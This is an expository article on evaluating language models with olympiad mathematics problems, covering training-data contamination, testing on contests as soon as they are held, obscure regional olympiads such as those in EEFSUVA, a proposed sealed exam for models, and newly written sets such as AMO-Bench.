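Problems can stay hard for models even after decades online. Luong and colleagues adapted Problem 2 of USAMO 1994 into a puzzle about 101 stones in a circle. Each stone is red, white or blue, and neighbours always have different colours. A player may repaint one stone at a time, and the task is to prove that a certain final colouring cannot be reached. One can go round the circle, count the places where white follows blue and subtract those where blue follows white. No legal move changes the result, but the starting and final colourings give different values. Luong and colleagues call this a standard, easy problem, yet no model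 found a quantity of this kind.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, compared results on well-known sources, the IMO shortlist and the USAMO, with results on less circulated ones, many of which its researchers had to translate. Models did worse on the well-known problems, the opposite of what would be expected if memory were the main influence. The best model's accuracy was 18.0% on the shortlist and 35.1% on the USAMO, compared with 34.2% on the International Zhautykov Olympiad, held in Kazakhstan, and 63.5% on Bulgarian seasonal contests. The sources also differ in difficulty, which could easily hide a moderate benefit from memory, but the shortlist problems were still hard for models despite being well known.

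Another check is to change a known problem and see whether the score falls. *MathConstruct* (2025) used olympiad problems that had already been modified, and found that rewording them further made little difference to scores.

### New problems that were already online

A new contest problem can closely resemble one that is already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT questions. They list eight AIME questions and one HMMT question that closely resemble problems found online.

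The first question of the 2025 AIME I, about 17 and 97 in base b, also appears on the question site Quora, with the digits written out as b + 7 and 9b + 7. Another question asks how many ways a 3 × 9 grid can be filled according to the rules of Sudoku, and a similar one appears on Mathematics Stack Exchange. A third, about a trapezoid with a circle inside it, has a match on a tutoring site that uses different numbers and asks for a different length.

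These matches affect more than a quarter of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, mostly easier ones that strong models would probably have solved anyway. Balunovic and colleagues judged that the matches did not change the overall results. If the matches helped at all, they raised AIME 2025 scores and so made AIME 2024 look less contaminated than it was.

The search did not cover the USAMO or the IMO. Close copies are probably rarer there, since the committee that selects IMO problems looks for originality and each problem needs a full proof. But no committee can know every problem posted in every language, so testers should search for a problem as well as check its date before calling it fresh.

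### Scores that contamination cannot explain

Contamination can explain a model's high score on AIME 2024, but not a high score on a contest held a few days before the test. MathArena usually tests models within hours or days of a contest. A company could in theory update a model with the new problems in that time, but Balunovic and colleagues point out that training takes much longer.

Google's model, which achieved a gold-medal score at IMO 2025, and Xiaohongshu's, which got full marks a year later, also cannot have memorised the solutions, because these did not exist when the models were trained.

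Near copies could have helped with a problem or two, but they probably don't explain good results on a whole exam of problems chosen for their originality. Tuning on earlier exams may well have contributed more. A company that spends a year improving its scores on old olympiads should end up with a model that can solve olympiad problems it has never seen, though it may be much weaker in other areas of mathematics.

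## Testing on a contest as soon as it is held

The simplest way to get fresh problems is to wait for the next contest and immediately test existing models on it. MathArena has done this since early 2025. Researchers in other fields use the same idea. LiveBench collects recently released questions and LiveCodeBench collects recent programming problems, according to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026).

The main alternative is a private test such as FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, whose owners keep the questions secret. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify scores on a private test, and that its owners can give some companies access and not others. Writing the questions is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors, whereas contest organisers already write and check new problems every year.

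### MathArena's procedure

MathArena first chooses contests that are hard enough to be informative. In 2025 it took 162 problems from seven sources: the USAMO, the IMO, the AIME, three university-run tournaments and Project Euler. The team also tried Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for younger students, but dropped it because models had already saturated it. MathArena included few proof contests because people had to mark the solutions.

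After a contest, the team copies the problems into a standard format and checks each one by hand. For HMMT 2026, a text-recognition model extracted the text from the official PDFs and people corrected its mistakes. The team left out questions requiring a proof or a construction because a program could not mark them. The tests are so small that one miscopied AIME question affects a thirtieth of the score.

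The team then runs the models, ideally within hours or days. It picks those that compete for the best score overall, the best score among open-weight models, or the best score at a given price. Each model makes four attempts at every problem, using the settings its developer recommends. The team does not adjust the settings and try again, because that would amount to tuning the model to the test. Balunovic and colleagues describe experiments that covered more than 50 models and cost about $2,000 in fees to the companies that host them.

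For final-answer problems, a program converts each answer into a standard mathematical form, so that it accepts 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. A language model checks the answers separately, and people review every case where the program and the model disagree. By 2026 they disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers. People also review suspiciously short answers, because a hosting company may have cut the model off.

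MathArena publishes the scores and nearly all the models' answers on its website, where anyone can check the marking. It puts a warning sign next to each model released after the contest. The same sign applies to a model released a week later, which had almost certainly finished training before the contest, and to one released six months later, which could well have trained on the solutions.

### Replacing saturated contests

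Within a year, models had saturated most of these tests. MathArena kept adding problems from Project Euler but retired the other 2025 contests in its first round. The table lists the contests in that round and those it had added by May 2026, with the number of problems in each.

| Type | First round | Added by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | AIME 2025 (30), HMMT 2025 (30), BRUMO 2025 (30), CMIMC 2025 (40) | AIME 2026 (30), HMMT 2026 (33), Kangaroo 2025 (168), Apex (12), Apex Shortlist (48) |
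| Proof | USAMO 2025 (6), IMO 2025 (6) | IMC 2025 (10), Miklós Schweitzer 2025 (10), Putnam 2025 (12), USAMO 2026 (6) |
| Programming | Project Euler (at least 20) | one new Project Euler problem a week |

*Beyond Benchmarks* calls the result an evaluation platform, meaning a collection of tests that its maintainers keep changing as models improve. The platform also includes questions based on new research papers.

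The team brought back Math Kangaroo in a different form, putting each problem's text, drawing and answer options into a single image that the model had to read. Leading models did worse than the contest's level would suggest, and Claude Opus 4.6 got only 72% right. A contest that is too easy as text can therefore still test how well models read images.

For two of the new proof contests, the organisers gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest and had their own juries mark the solutions. The Putnam jury accepted six sets of solutions, knowing that AI had written them. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian contest for advanced students, marked one set without knowing that it was written by AI. Official marking means MathArena doesn't have to guess at the marking scheme, which it had to do for USAMO 2025.

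Apex was an attempt to find contest problems that were still hard for language models. In August 2025 the team searched that year's contests for candidates and rewrote some proof problems so that they had a final answer. It then gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 four attempts each at every candidate. The 12 problems that no model solved in any of the 16 attempts became Apex. Another 48, which at least one model failed at least once, became the Apex Shortlist.

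This is selection by failure, which means keeping a problem in a test because certain models could not solve it. It puts those models at a disadvantage, because some of their failures are bad luck. If each of the four models solved a certain problem 10% of the time, and the attempts were independent, all 16 of them would fail with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%. The problem could easily enter Apex, and the four models would start with a score of zero on it. A fifth model of the same ability would average 10%. Apex is unfair to those four models, but this kind of bad luck cannot explain why a later model reached 80%.

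### How a fresh paper expires

Contest problems stay fresh only until developers train the next generation of models. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason despite distractions, reports that Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2024 and two Qwen3 models in August 2025.

| Paper | Held in | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | February 2024 | not fresh | not fresh |
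| AIME 2025 | February 2025 | fresh | not fresh |
| AIME 2026 | February 2026 | fresh | fresh |

AIME 2025 could test Qwen2.5 on questions it had not seen, but six months later it could no longer do this for that model's successors. If a Qwen3 model scores higher, it may be more skilled, it may have seen the questions, or both.

The dates in the table apply to the models as Alibaba released them. Anyone who trains a model further must also check the new training data, since it may include problems from contests held after the model's release. A collection published after a model's release may also contain older problems. Google's IMO-Bench appeared in November 2025, after all three models, but *Seirênes* does not assume that every problem in it was new.

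MathArena probably shortens the time that a contest remains a fresh test, because it publishes the models' solutions. This puts worked answers on the web, where developers of later models may collect them. However, MathArena keeps correct answers to Project Euler problems private, because the site's rules forbid publishing them. It checks a model's answer by submitting it to the site.

An old model cannot have trained on the problems of a new contest, so the clean way to compare old and new models is to run both on the latest contest before the next generation of models comes out. Epoch AI did something similar for its study of contest difficulty. It used MathArena's software to run OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading model of 2024, on the AIME, because MathArena had never tested that model.

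An old model can be tested on a new contest only while the model is still available. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a company can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Repeated testing also costs money, especially if people have to mark proofs. MathArena stopped marking new models on USAMO 2025 in June 2025, three months after the exam, and it no longer runs older models on every new test. Testing very weak models on a hard exam would reveal little, because they would all score close to zero.

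### Comparing one year's paper with another's

Newer models may have trained on an old contest's problems, so testers often compare last year's model on last year's contest with this year's model on this year's contest. Neither model has seen its problems before, but the difference between the scores reflects any change in difficulty as well as progress.

MOHS ratings show how large the second effect can be. The table gives the points a model would score on three papers if it solved every problem up to a certain rating and none above it. The ratings come from Chen and, for IMO 2025, from Epoch AI.

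| Highest rating the model can solve | IMO 2024 | USAMO 2025 | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| 25 | 21 | 21 | 35 |
| 35 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 42 | 35 |

A model that can solve problems rated up to 25 scores 21 on IMO 2024, eight points short of gold. The same model, with no improvement, scores 35 on IMO 2025 and wins gold. A model that can solve problems rated up to 45 gets full marks in 2024 but only 35 in 2025.

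Difficulty had varied this much before. The ratings cover the 26 IMO papers from 2000 to 2025. The model with a limit of 25 would have solved all six problems in 2001 but only two in each of 2006 and 2017. It would have averaged about 25 points, with a standard deviation of about six. In six of the 25 years after 2000, it would have solved two more or two fewer problems than the year before.

Real models have no such sharp limit, so a change in difficulty would probably move their scores less. But a 14-point rise between two IMO papers could still come entirely from the choice of problems. Medal cut-offs correct for only part of this, because the gold cut-off rose by six points from 2024 to 2025 while the unchanged model's score rose by 14.

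A better correction is to have some models take both years' papers. In MathArena's formula for combining tests, a model's chance of solving a problem depends on its capability minus the problem's difficulty, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If the 2025 models took only the 2025 papers and the 2026 models only the 2026 papers, no one could tell from the results whether the newer models were strong and their papers hard, or the models weaker and the papers easy. Comparing one model's results on both years' papers shows which year's were harder and so puts all the scores on one scale.

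The linking model should be an old one that trained on neither paper. A newer model may have trained on the older paper, which would make that paper look too easy. The older models that scored well on it would then look weaker than they were, and progress since then would look faster than it was.

### A sealed exam for models

Even on a fresh paper, each company can choose its own testing conditions and decide whether to publish the result. In March 2026 Cruz and Aji, of the AI university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, proposed an "LLM Olympiad" that would take these choices away from companies. They intended it for language models in general, not only for mathematics. It would work as follows:

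1. The organisers publish the rules and spend four to six weeks collecting tasks from outside authors, who may not enter a model in the same round.
2. A small committee selects the tasks over about four weeks and locks them in an encrypted file. It publishes a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents.
3. Developers have another four to six weeks to submit a model, which they may not change afterwards.
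4. The organisers run every model with the same software and the same limits on time, length and tools, which takes one or two weeks.
5. They publish the results and, two to four weeks later, the tasks and the scoring code.

The whole cycle would take about four or five months. Developers would not know in advance what kinds of task to expect, whereas they already know the IMO's format.

Cruz and Aji support the case for new tasks with a study in which other researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. In a second example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, but after researchers cleaned up the test, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. This example fits the proposal less well, because better-checked questions revealed the difference, and secrecy or common software would not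 have.

The secrecy is modelled on the IMO, where leaders see the shortlist before the contest but must not reveal it. The 666 contestants of 2026 came from at least 111 countries, so well over a hundred people had to keep the secret. Shortlisted problems that the jury doesn't choose stay confidential for another year. The IMO has also not published the longer list of countries' proposals since 1990, so organisers can use the rejected ones in other contests.

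The pandemic made these rules harder to enforce. In 2020, students sat the exam in their own countries in September, and could start at any time from 07:30 to 12:00 UTC. The first to start could therefore finish just as the last were starting. The regulations of IMO 2020 (2020) required everyone, including the contestants, to keep the problems secret until 23:59 UTC on the second day. They also kept the 2019 shortlist confidential until the end of the postponed contest.

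A sealed exam for models would be hard to run. Someone would have to write good tasks for an event with no reputation and keep them secret, with little in return. Cruz and Aji propose public credit and awards, but Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool, which suggests that this may not be enough. The organisers would also need computing power and staff. The proposed trial would have 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 items each, preferably ones a program can mark. A sample set of rules allows a model 30 seconds and 1,000 characters per answer, which is far too little for an olympiad proof. A version for proofs would need much longer runs and expert markers.

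Everyone would also have to trust the organisers. The hash shows that nobody changed the tasks after sealing them, but it doesn't show whether anyone leaked them. Cruz and Aji would divide the work among separate groups, so that no group controls the whole process. An error in the common software would affect every entry, so they would require the organisers to disclose the error and rerun all the models.

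The hardest problem is that companies do not hand over their best models. Organisers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but they can reach a closed one only through the company's servers. The company could promise not to change the model during the exam, but nobody outside could tell if it sent the questions to a different system. It would also see the questions, so the organisers could not safely reuse them. Cruz and Aji would list closed models separately and say that their strongest assurances apply only to open-weight ones. But the exam would then be least reliable for the models people most want to know about, since in May 2026 the best open-weight model was 20 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 in MathArena's overall ranking.

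Nobody has yet tried the full procedure, but Xiaohongshu's entry at IMO 2026 combined secret problems with outside marking, according to The Standard. The company ran its own model, so outsiders had to rely on its account of how the model had produced the solutions.

### Twelve problems a year

The USAMO and the IMO keep their problems secret until the contest, but together they supply only twelve new ones a year. At that rate, collecting the roughly 135 problems needed to distinguish a solve rate of 0.90 from one of 0.98 would take more than eleven years.

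The timing is also awkward, because neither contest is held in the eight months between the IMO in July and the USAMO in March. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly after IMO 2025, and released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 before the next USAMO, so neither contest produced a new paper while GPT-5 was the company's latest model.

Some tests have no such shortage. *Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models compress newly published text, which depends on how well they predict it, and people publish new text every day. Olympiad problems take much longer to produce. Adding university contests helps somewhat, but the four proof contests that MathArena had added by May 2026 had only 38 problems in total, many of them at undergraduate level. The unused problems on the IMO shortlist are at the right level, but testers have to wait a year for them.

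## Problems from little-circulated olympiads

Dozens of countries hold their own olympiads, and neighbouring countries often hold joint ones. Together these contests produce far more problems each year than the twelve in the USAMO and IMO, and many have decades of old papers that few people outside the region have read. A model is less likely to have memorised the solution to a problem that has few copies online. Several research teams have therefore built tests from these contests, hoping that old but obscure problems would work almost as well as new ones.

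### The EEFSUVA test

Khatibi and colleagues argued for using little-circulated olympiads when they introduced the EEFSUVA benchmark in 2025. They found that other researchers had used USAMO and IMO problems so heavily that going back to older years was fruitless, so they turned to regional and national contests in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They describe the problems from these contests as about as hard as the IMO's, known for demanding unusual techniques, and much rarer online.

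The sources include the Soviet Union's All-Union olympiads, Romanian and Bulgarian competitions, the Balkan olympiad and its junior version, and the Zhautykov olympiad in Kazakhstan. Every problem came from the open web. Some are by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, whose *Mathematical Trivium* lists problems he thought any physics student should be able to solve. Those problems need university mathematics, which olympiad problems avoid.

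EEFSUVA contains only problems with numerical answers, so nobody has to mark proofs. More than half are in combinatorics, and number theory is the next largest group. In one sample problem, a graph (a set of points with some pairs joined by edges) has nine points, and any five of them have at least two edges between them. The solver must find the smallest possible number of edges.

Three separate triangles meet the condition with nine edges. To show that nine is the minimum, let a(n) be the smallest number of edges possible for n points. Removing each point in turn from a graph with n + 1 points leaves n + 1 smaller graphs, each with at least a(n) edges. Each edge appears in n − 1 of them, so a(n + 1) is at least (n + 1)/(n − 1) times a(n). Since a(5) = 2, rounding up at each step gives at least 3, 5, 7 and 9 edges for 6, 7, 8 and 9 points.

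Another sample problem asks for the greatest integer n above 10 that leaves an odd remainder when divided by every perfect square between 2 and n/2. A short program would find the answer, 505, almost at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both sample problems wrong, and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, got both right.

Khatibi and colleagues gave the models the problems in a chat and allowed two attempts at each. GPT-5 Thinking solved 35.89% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none. The team called the results preliminary and offered several explanations, including the models' limited exposure to these contests, the way they reason and the difficulty of the problems.

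### The coins and the boxes

One problem shows what the team meant by habits of reasoning. There are n boxes, numbered 1 to n, and box i starts with i coins. At each step, the player chooses k + 1 boxes, removes at least half the coins from k of them, and adds as many coins to the remaining one as its number. The game ends when a box is empty. The task is to find, for a given k, the smallest n ≥ k + 1 that allows the game to go on forever.

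Gemini analysed particular cases, but then set that analysis aside for a formula it attributed to the IMO Shortlist. Its answer was wrong, as the correct one is 2^k + k − 1, which gives 2, 5 and 10 boxes for k = 1, 2 and 3.

For k = 2, five boxes are enough, and the player needs to use only boxes 3, 4 and 5. The table shows the coins in each after every step.

| Step | Box refilled | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
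|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Step 7 leaves the same coins as step 4, so the player can repeat the last three moves forever.

Four boxes are too few, and the same argument works for every k. The proof counts how many times each box can be halved before it is empty. Each step uses up at least k of these halvings, one for each box that loses coins, so the refilled box has to gain k to make up for them. Box i can gain k halvings at once only if i is at least 2^k − 1, which is just enough to take a box from one coin to 2^k. In an endless game the player must keep refilling at least k + 1 different boxes, because any box that only loses coins soon runs out. With fewer than 2^k + k − 1 boxes, at most k of them have high enough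 numbers, and none can gain more than k. The total number of halvings therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the player refills a lower-numbered box. An endless game would make it fall infinitely many times, which is impossible. *A collection of combinatorics problems*, a web page of worked solutions, gives the full proof.

Cyprus proposed the problem, which was Problem 3 at the 2020 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad. In *Balkan Mathematical Olympiad 2020*, the British team leader, Bhattacharyya, comments that it may take a while to get any intuition for the right kind of formula, and that extensive trials with small numbers can be very useful. Gemini had tried some small numbers but then ignored the results. The problem was hard for students too. Of the six on the British team, one earned all 10 points, one earned 8, and four earned none.

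Khatibi and colleagues see a general pattern in which a model, given a question that resembles something in its training data, may apply a remembered template without checking that it fits. In another case, a small change to a problem led the model to do this, and it had no clear strategy once it reached a singularity, a point where the usual method breaks down.

This is a plausible reading, but the formula may not have come from Gemini's training data. Petrov and colleagues had found that the same model often cited theorems that do not exist, so it may have invented both the formula and its source. A better test of reliance on templates would give the model many pairs of problems that look alike but need different methods, and count how often it uses the wrong one.

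### GPT-5's 36% and Gemini's zero

The paper gives inconsistent counts of its problems. GPT-5's score of 35.89% fits 14 correct answers out of 39, and no other total below 78 gives that percentage. If the set has 39 problems, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 52%.

Khatibi and colleagues conclude that the models did notably worse on EEFSUVA than on other olympiad tests, but they compare marks for proofs with marks for final answers, which are usually much easier to get right. IMO-AnswerBench, a set of final-answer problems by Luong and colleagues, is a closer match to EEFSUVA. The table also includes MathArena's results on IMO 2025 and a Chinese-language olympiad test from *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues.

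| Test | What counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEFSUVA | final answers, two attempts | 35.89% | 0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench, all problems | final answers | 65.6% | 68.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench, combinatorics only | final answers | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Chinese-language test | score for correctness | 48 | 48 |
| IMO 2025 | proofs, best of 32 | 38% | 32% |

GPT-5's score on EEFSUVA is well below its 65.6% on IMO-AnswerBench, but some of the gap comes from the choice of subjects. Combinatorics was GPT-5's worst subject on IMO-AnswerBench, and it makes up more than half of EEFSUVA. With the same share of combinatorics, GPT-5's IMO-AnswerBench score would have been at most a little under 60%. The remaining gap could be due to unfamiliar problems or to harder ones.

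Gemini's score of zero is much stranger. The two models were close on every other test in the table. Jiang and colleagues rated GPT-5's solutions higher for logical coherence, by 47 to 39, but gave both models the same score for correctness. If Gemini solved EEFSUVA problems at the same 48% rate as combinatorics problems in IMO-AnswerBench, its chance of failing all 39 would be less than one in a hundred billion. Even a model that solved only 10% of them would fail all 39 less than 2% of the time. It is hard to see how a shortage of Eastern European problems in the training data could have left one model with no right answers and the other with 14.

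The result would be easy to explain if the team had kept only problems that Gemini got wrong, as MathArena did with four models for Apex. Gemini would then score zero, while GPT-5, which makes different mistakes, would still solve some of them. GPT-5's 36% would be its score on problems Gemini had failed, so it would not show how well GPT-5 does on Eastern European contests in general. A technical fault in the Gemini runs could also explain the zero. A list of every problem the team tried, including any it rejected, would show whether it had selected them this way.

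The test conditions also make wrong answers hard to interpret. According to Khatibi and colleagues, Gemini seemed to rely on what it had learned or search the web, and it was less likely to search when a question looked familiar. Many of the source files include solutions, so a search could turn up the answer. A model that failed may have been unable to solve the problem or may just not have looked it up. The team also raises this difficulty and wonders why a stuck model did not notice a published solution.

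Both scores are also out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its full marks on IMO 2026, would probably solve most of EEFSUVA.

### How obscure the sources are

Khatibi and colleagues describe the contests as under-circulated, but they also say that the problems were almost certainly in the models' training data. Both can be true, because an obscure problem may appear there only once or twice, too rarely for a model to memorise it, whereas a famous IMO problem may appear hundreds of times. If so, a low score shows at most that a few copies were not enough for the model to memorise the answer. It does not show how well the model copes with new mathematics.

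Several of the sources are not especially obscure either. The team used John Scholes's English collection of Soviet problems from 1961 to 1992, which is well known to olympiad students. It also used American booklets of problems and solutions from national contests around the world, compiled by Titu Andreescu and others around 2000. Students preparing for the IMO have used these for decades. The coin problem was also easy to find, since Art of Problem Solving hosts the whole 2020 Balkan paper and at least one other site gives a complete solution.

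The Balkan olympiad overlaps with the IMO. More than two thirds of the 2020 Balkan contestants had sat that year's IMO a few weeks earlier, according to Bhattacharyya, and 14 of the 18 teams included at least four members of their country's IMO team. The contests also share a supply of problems. The 2020 Balkan shortlist sent to team leaders omitted four problems that countries had submitted, because their authors wanted to be able to use them in another competition.

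Newer collections are making such contests even less obscure. *MathNet* (2026), a large set of olympiad problems for testing reasoning and search, includes the All-Union olympiads from 1961 to 1991, the Balkan olympiad and its shortlists from 2004 to 2025, and the Junior Balkan from 2003 to 2023. Much of what EEFSUVA gathered from scattered PDF files is now in a single dataset.

The completion test that Wu and colleagues used on the AIME could measure how obscure a contest is to a model. If the model can complete old IMO problems word for word but not old Balkan ones, it has probably memorised fewer of the Balkan problems. Without this test, testers have to guess how many of a contest's problems a model has memorised, based on how well people know the contest.

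### Little-known problems can be easy

A low score on an obscure contest does not prove that models depend on memory, since models can also do well on little-known problems. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) gave three models competition problems in calculus, geometry and discrete mathematics that other tests seldom use. DeepSeek-V3 answered the vast majority correctly. A version of the same model got only 37.0% on IMO-AnswerBench, although IMO problems are far better known.

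The study also checked the models' reasoning and found that logical errors were the most common kind in all three subjects. In calculus, most of the mistakes by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were logical, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly made computational errors. In discrete mathematics, all of DeepSeek-V3's errors were logical. Petrov and colleagues had also found that logical errors were the most common kind on USAMO 2025, so these models tended to fail in much the same way on famous and obscure problems.

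In *The Open Proof Corpus*, the best model did worse on the IMO shortlist than on Bulgarian contests and the Zhautykov olympiad. EEFSUVA draws on both of these less-known sources to improve on famous problems, even though they had already proved easier for a model. Khatibi and colleagues may have picked the hardest problems from each contest, but then difficulty would explain the low scores at least as well as obscurity.

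A tester could separate the effects of memory and difficulty by pairing each obscure problem with a famous one that students found equally hard. A model that relies on memory should do better on the famous problems. Bhattacharyya's report gives every British student's marks on each problem, so suitable data exists for some regional contests. However, the students differ between contests. Britain deliberately sends students with little or no international experience to the Balkan, so a problem that two out of six British students solve there may be easier than one that two out of six solve at the IMO.

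### Printed books and national websites

OlymMATH consists of 200 problems collected by hand from printed publications, in order to find problems that might not be online. Experts checked them. The problems cover four areas of mathematics and have numerical answers. Half are easy, at about entry level for an olympiad, and half are hard.

The hard half was a real challenge for the models of early 2025. The table gives some of their scores on the English version.

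| Model | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high setting | 91.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.5% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.6% | 19.5% |

Like the hard problems, the easy ones had appeared only in print, yet three of the four models got over 90% of them right. Difficulty clearly mattered more than whether the problems had been online. Gemini's zero on EEFSUVA looks even odder given the results in the table, since an early version of the same model had solved more than half of a set of hard problems chosen for their low exposure.

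The models sometimes guessed an answer from a pattern without a rigorous argument, and their results differed consistently between languages. A problem taken from print may not be new to a model, because books often reprint contest problems that are also on the web. But copying from print avoids choosing problems from the websites that developers download.

This protection ended when OlymMATH came out. To help other researchers, the team released more than 582,000 solution attempts by models, along with expert solutions. The release is useful for studying how models fail, but a developer who collects training data from the web could now pick up thousands of attempts at each problem.

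Researchers have also begun to use OlymMATH while developing their methods. *TreeAdv* (2026), which proposes a new way to train models by reinforcement learning, tests its method on both halves of OlymMATH, among other benchmarks. This is a normal use of a public test, but it brings the risk of tuning described earlier. The scores in the table are also more than a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 probably solve most of the hard half.

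National websites are another source. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) took problems from French, German, Dutch, Japanese, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Russian sites, mainly to test models in many languages without depending entirely on machine translation, which can introduce mistakes. A problem that exists only in Slovak probably also has fewer copies online than one in English. But the paper lists the address of each site, which makes the problems easier for other people to find.

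### Obscure and recent

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used contests that were both little known and new to test models in English, Portuguese and Turkish. For Portuguese and Turkish, the researchers had the 30 questions of AIME 2026 translated by machine and checked by native speakers, and also found problems originally written in each language. The translated questions show the effect of the language because the mathematics stays the same, while the problems written in Portuguese and Turkish cannot contain translation errors.

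The Turkish problems came from an olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after the public release of every model in the study, so they were fresh for all the models. The researchers also searched for copies of the problems and found only the organiser's own PDF, whereas copies of AIME problems enter public collections within days. This scarcity may help keep the problems fresh for some later models too, but only until others republish them. *MathNet* already includes Turkish olympiads from 2000 to 2024, so a future edition could easily add the 2026 problems.

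Some developers use the newest contest from their own country. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, reports results on the first round of the 2026 Korean Mathematical Olympiad alongside AIME 2026 and Apex. The company ran the model eight times on each problem, graded only the final answers and averaged the results. It counted any attempt that reached the model's length limit as wrong.

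The Korean olympiad may be obscure to an American company that trains mostly on English text, but probably not to a Korean one. SK Telecom's training data may well include many years of Korean contest papers, from which a model could learn the style of problem the organisers like to set. The same score on this exam could therefore mean different things for a Korean and an American model, even if neither had seen any of its problems.

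## Newly written and altered olympiad problems

Researchers can alter known problems or pay experts to write new ones instead of waiting for the next contest or searching for obscure old problems. New problems cost more and sometimes contain mistakes, while a model may still have an advantage on an altered problem if it has seen the original.

### Fifty new problems

AMO-Bench is a set of 50 original problems from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models. To build it, An, Cai and colleagues (2025) recruited problem writers who had won olympiad awards or had experience setting contest problems. Each writer had to supply a full solution. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in a later version of the AMO-Bench paper, report that Meituan paid contributors and the people who referred them $150 to $200 for every problem that passed the final check.

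Each problem had to pass three reviews:

1. At least three experts reviewed the problem blind. They checked that the statement was clear, that the solution was correct and that it needed only olympiad mathematics.
2. The team looked for runs of ten words that the problem shared with existing datasets and searched the web for similar problems. The reviewers also reported any close match they remembered from past contests.
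3. An expert had to judge the problem at least as hard as an IMO problem, and at least two leading models had to fail it. A model failed if it got any of three attempts wrong.

All 50 are final-answer problems. In one of them, the solver must find the smallest possible sum of 2,024 positive numbers x₁, x₂, …, x₂₀₂₄ that satisfy x_k + x_m ≥ km for every pair k < m. Pairing neighbours gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1·2, x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3·4 and so on up to x₂₀₂₃ + x₂₀₂₄ ≥ 2023·2024. These products add up to 1,382,935,444, so the sum cannot be smaller. The numbers x_k = k²/2 − 1/4 have exactly this sum, and they meet every condition because (k − m)² is at least 1 for any two different whole numbers.

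A model that finds the pairing but never checks that the total is possible still gets full credit. The solution is also short, which suggests the minimum difficulty is closer to that of an easy IMO problem than a hard one.

An and colleagues ran each of 26 models 32 times on every problem in *AMO-Bench* (Meituan LongCat, 2025). GPT-5 Thinking had the best average, 52.4%, and most models scored below 40%. GPT-5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 7,000 on AIME 2025. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro reached 63.1%, and in February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking reached 65.1%, the highest score listed on the project's page.

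That record is older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, and the best models probably score much higher now. By May 2026 even small open-weight models were close to it. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports 59.8% for SU-01, which has about 30 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

Fifty problems are enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but too few to rank models of similar ability reliably. Liu and colleagues calculated that Gemini 3 Pro could rank anywhere from first to fourth among the models they compared, and GPT-5 anywhere from third to thirteenth. They also studied 69 failed answers. In 18, the model tried to enumerate cases by brute force instead of reasoning, and in 12 it chose a poor strategy. Another 14, about a fifth of the total, failed because of formatting errors or unfollowed instructions, which had little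 to do with mathematics.

Readers soon found faults that the reviews had missed. Problem 35 asked for five positive integers where the author had meant non-negative ones, which changed the answer. Meituan corrected it five days after releasing the set. The user who reported this also noticed that Problem 26 was nearly the same as an existing contest problem. Problems 38 and 39 resemble the content of two research papers. Four others involve such complicated numbers that a model without a calculator may fail on the arithmetic alone. In total, Meituan LongCat lists reported weaknesses in eight of the 50 problems, each worth two percentage points.

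### What filtering by failure does to a score

AMO-Bench's third review selects for problems that models fail to solve, a method MathArena had used more strictly for Apex. Such filtering puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage and makes the final set harder than the pool it came from.

Suppose a team collects 100 problems, half of them easy and half hard. Models A, B and C each solve 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, so each would score 60% on the full collection. Each model fails the same problems on every attempt, and within each half the three models fail independently. The team keeps only the problems that both A and B fail.

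| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems collected | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Problems kept, on average | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Kept problems that C solves | 0.45 | 7.35 | 7.8 |

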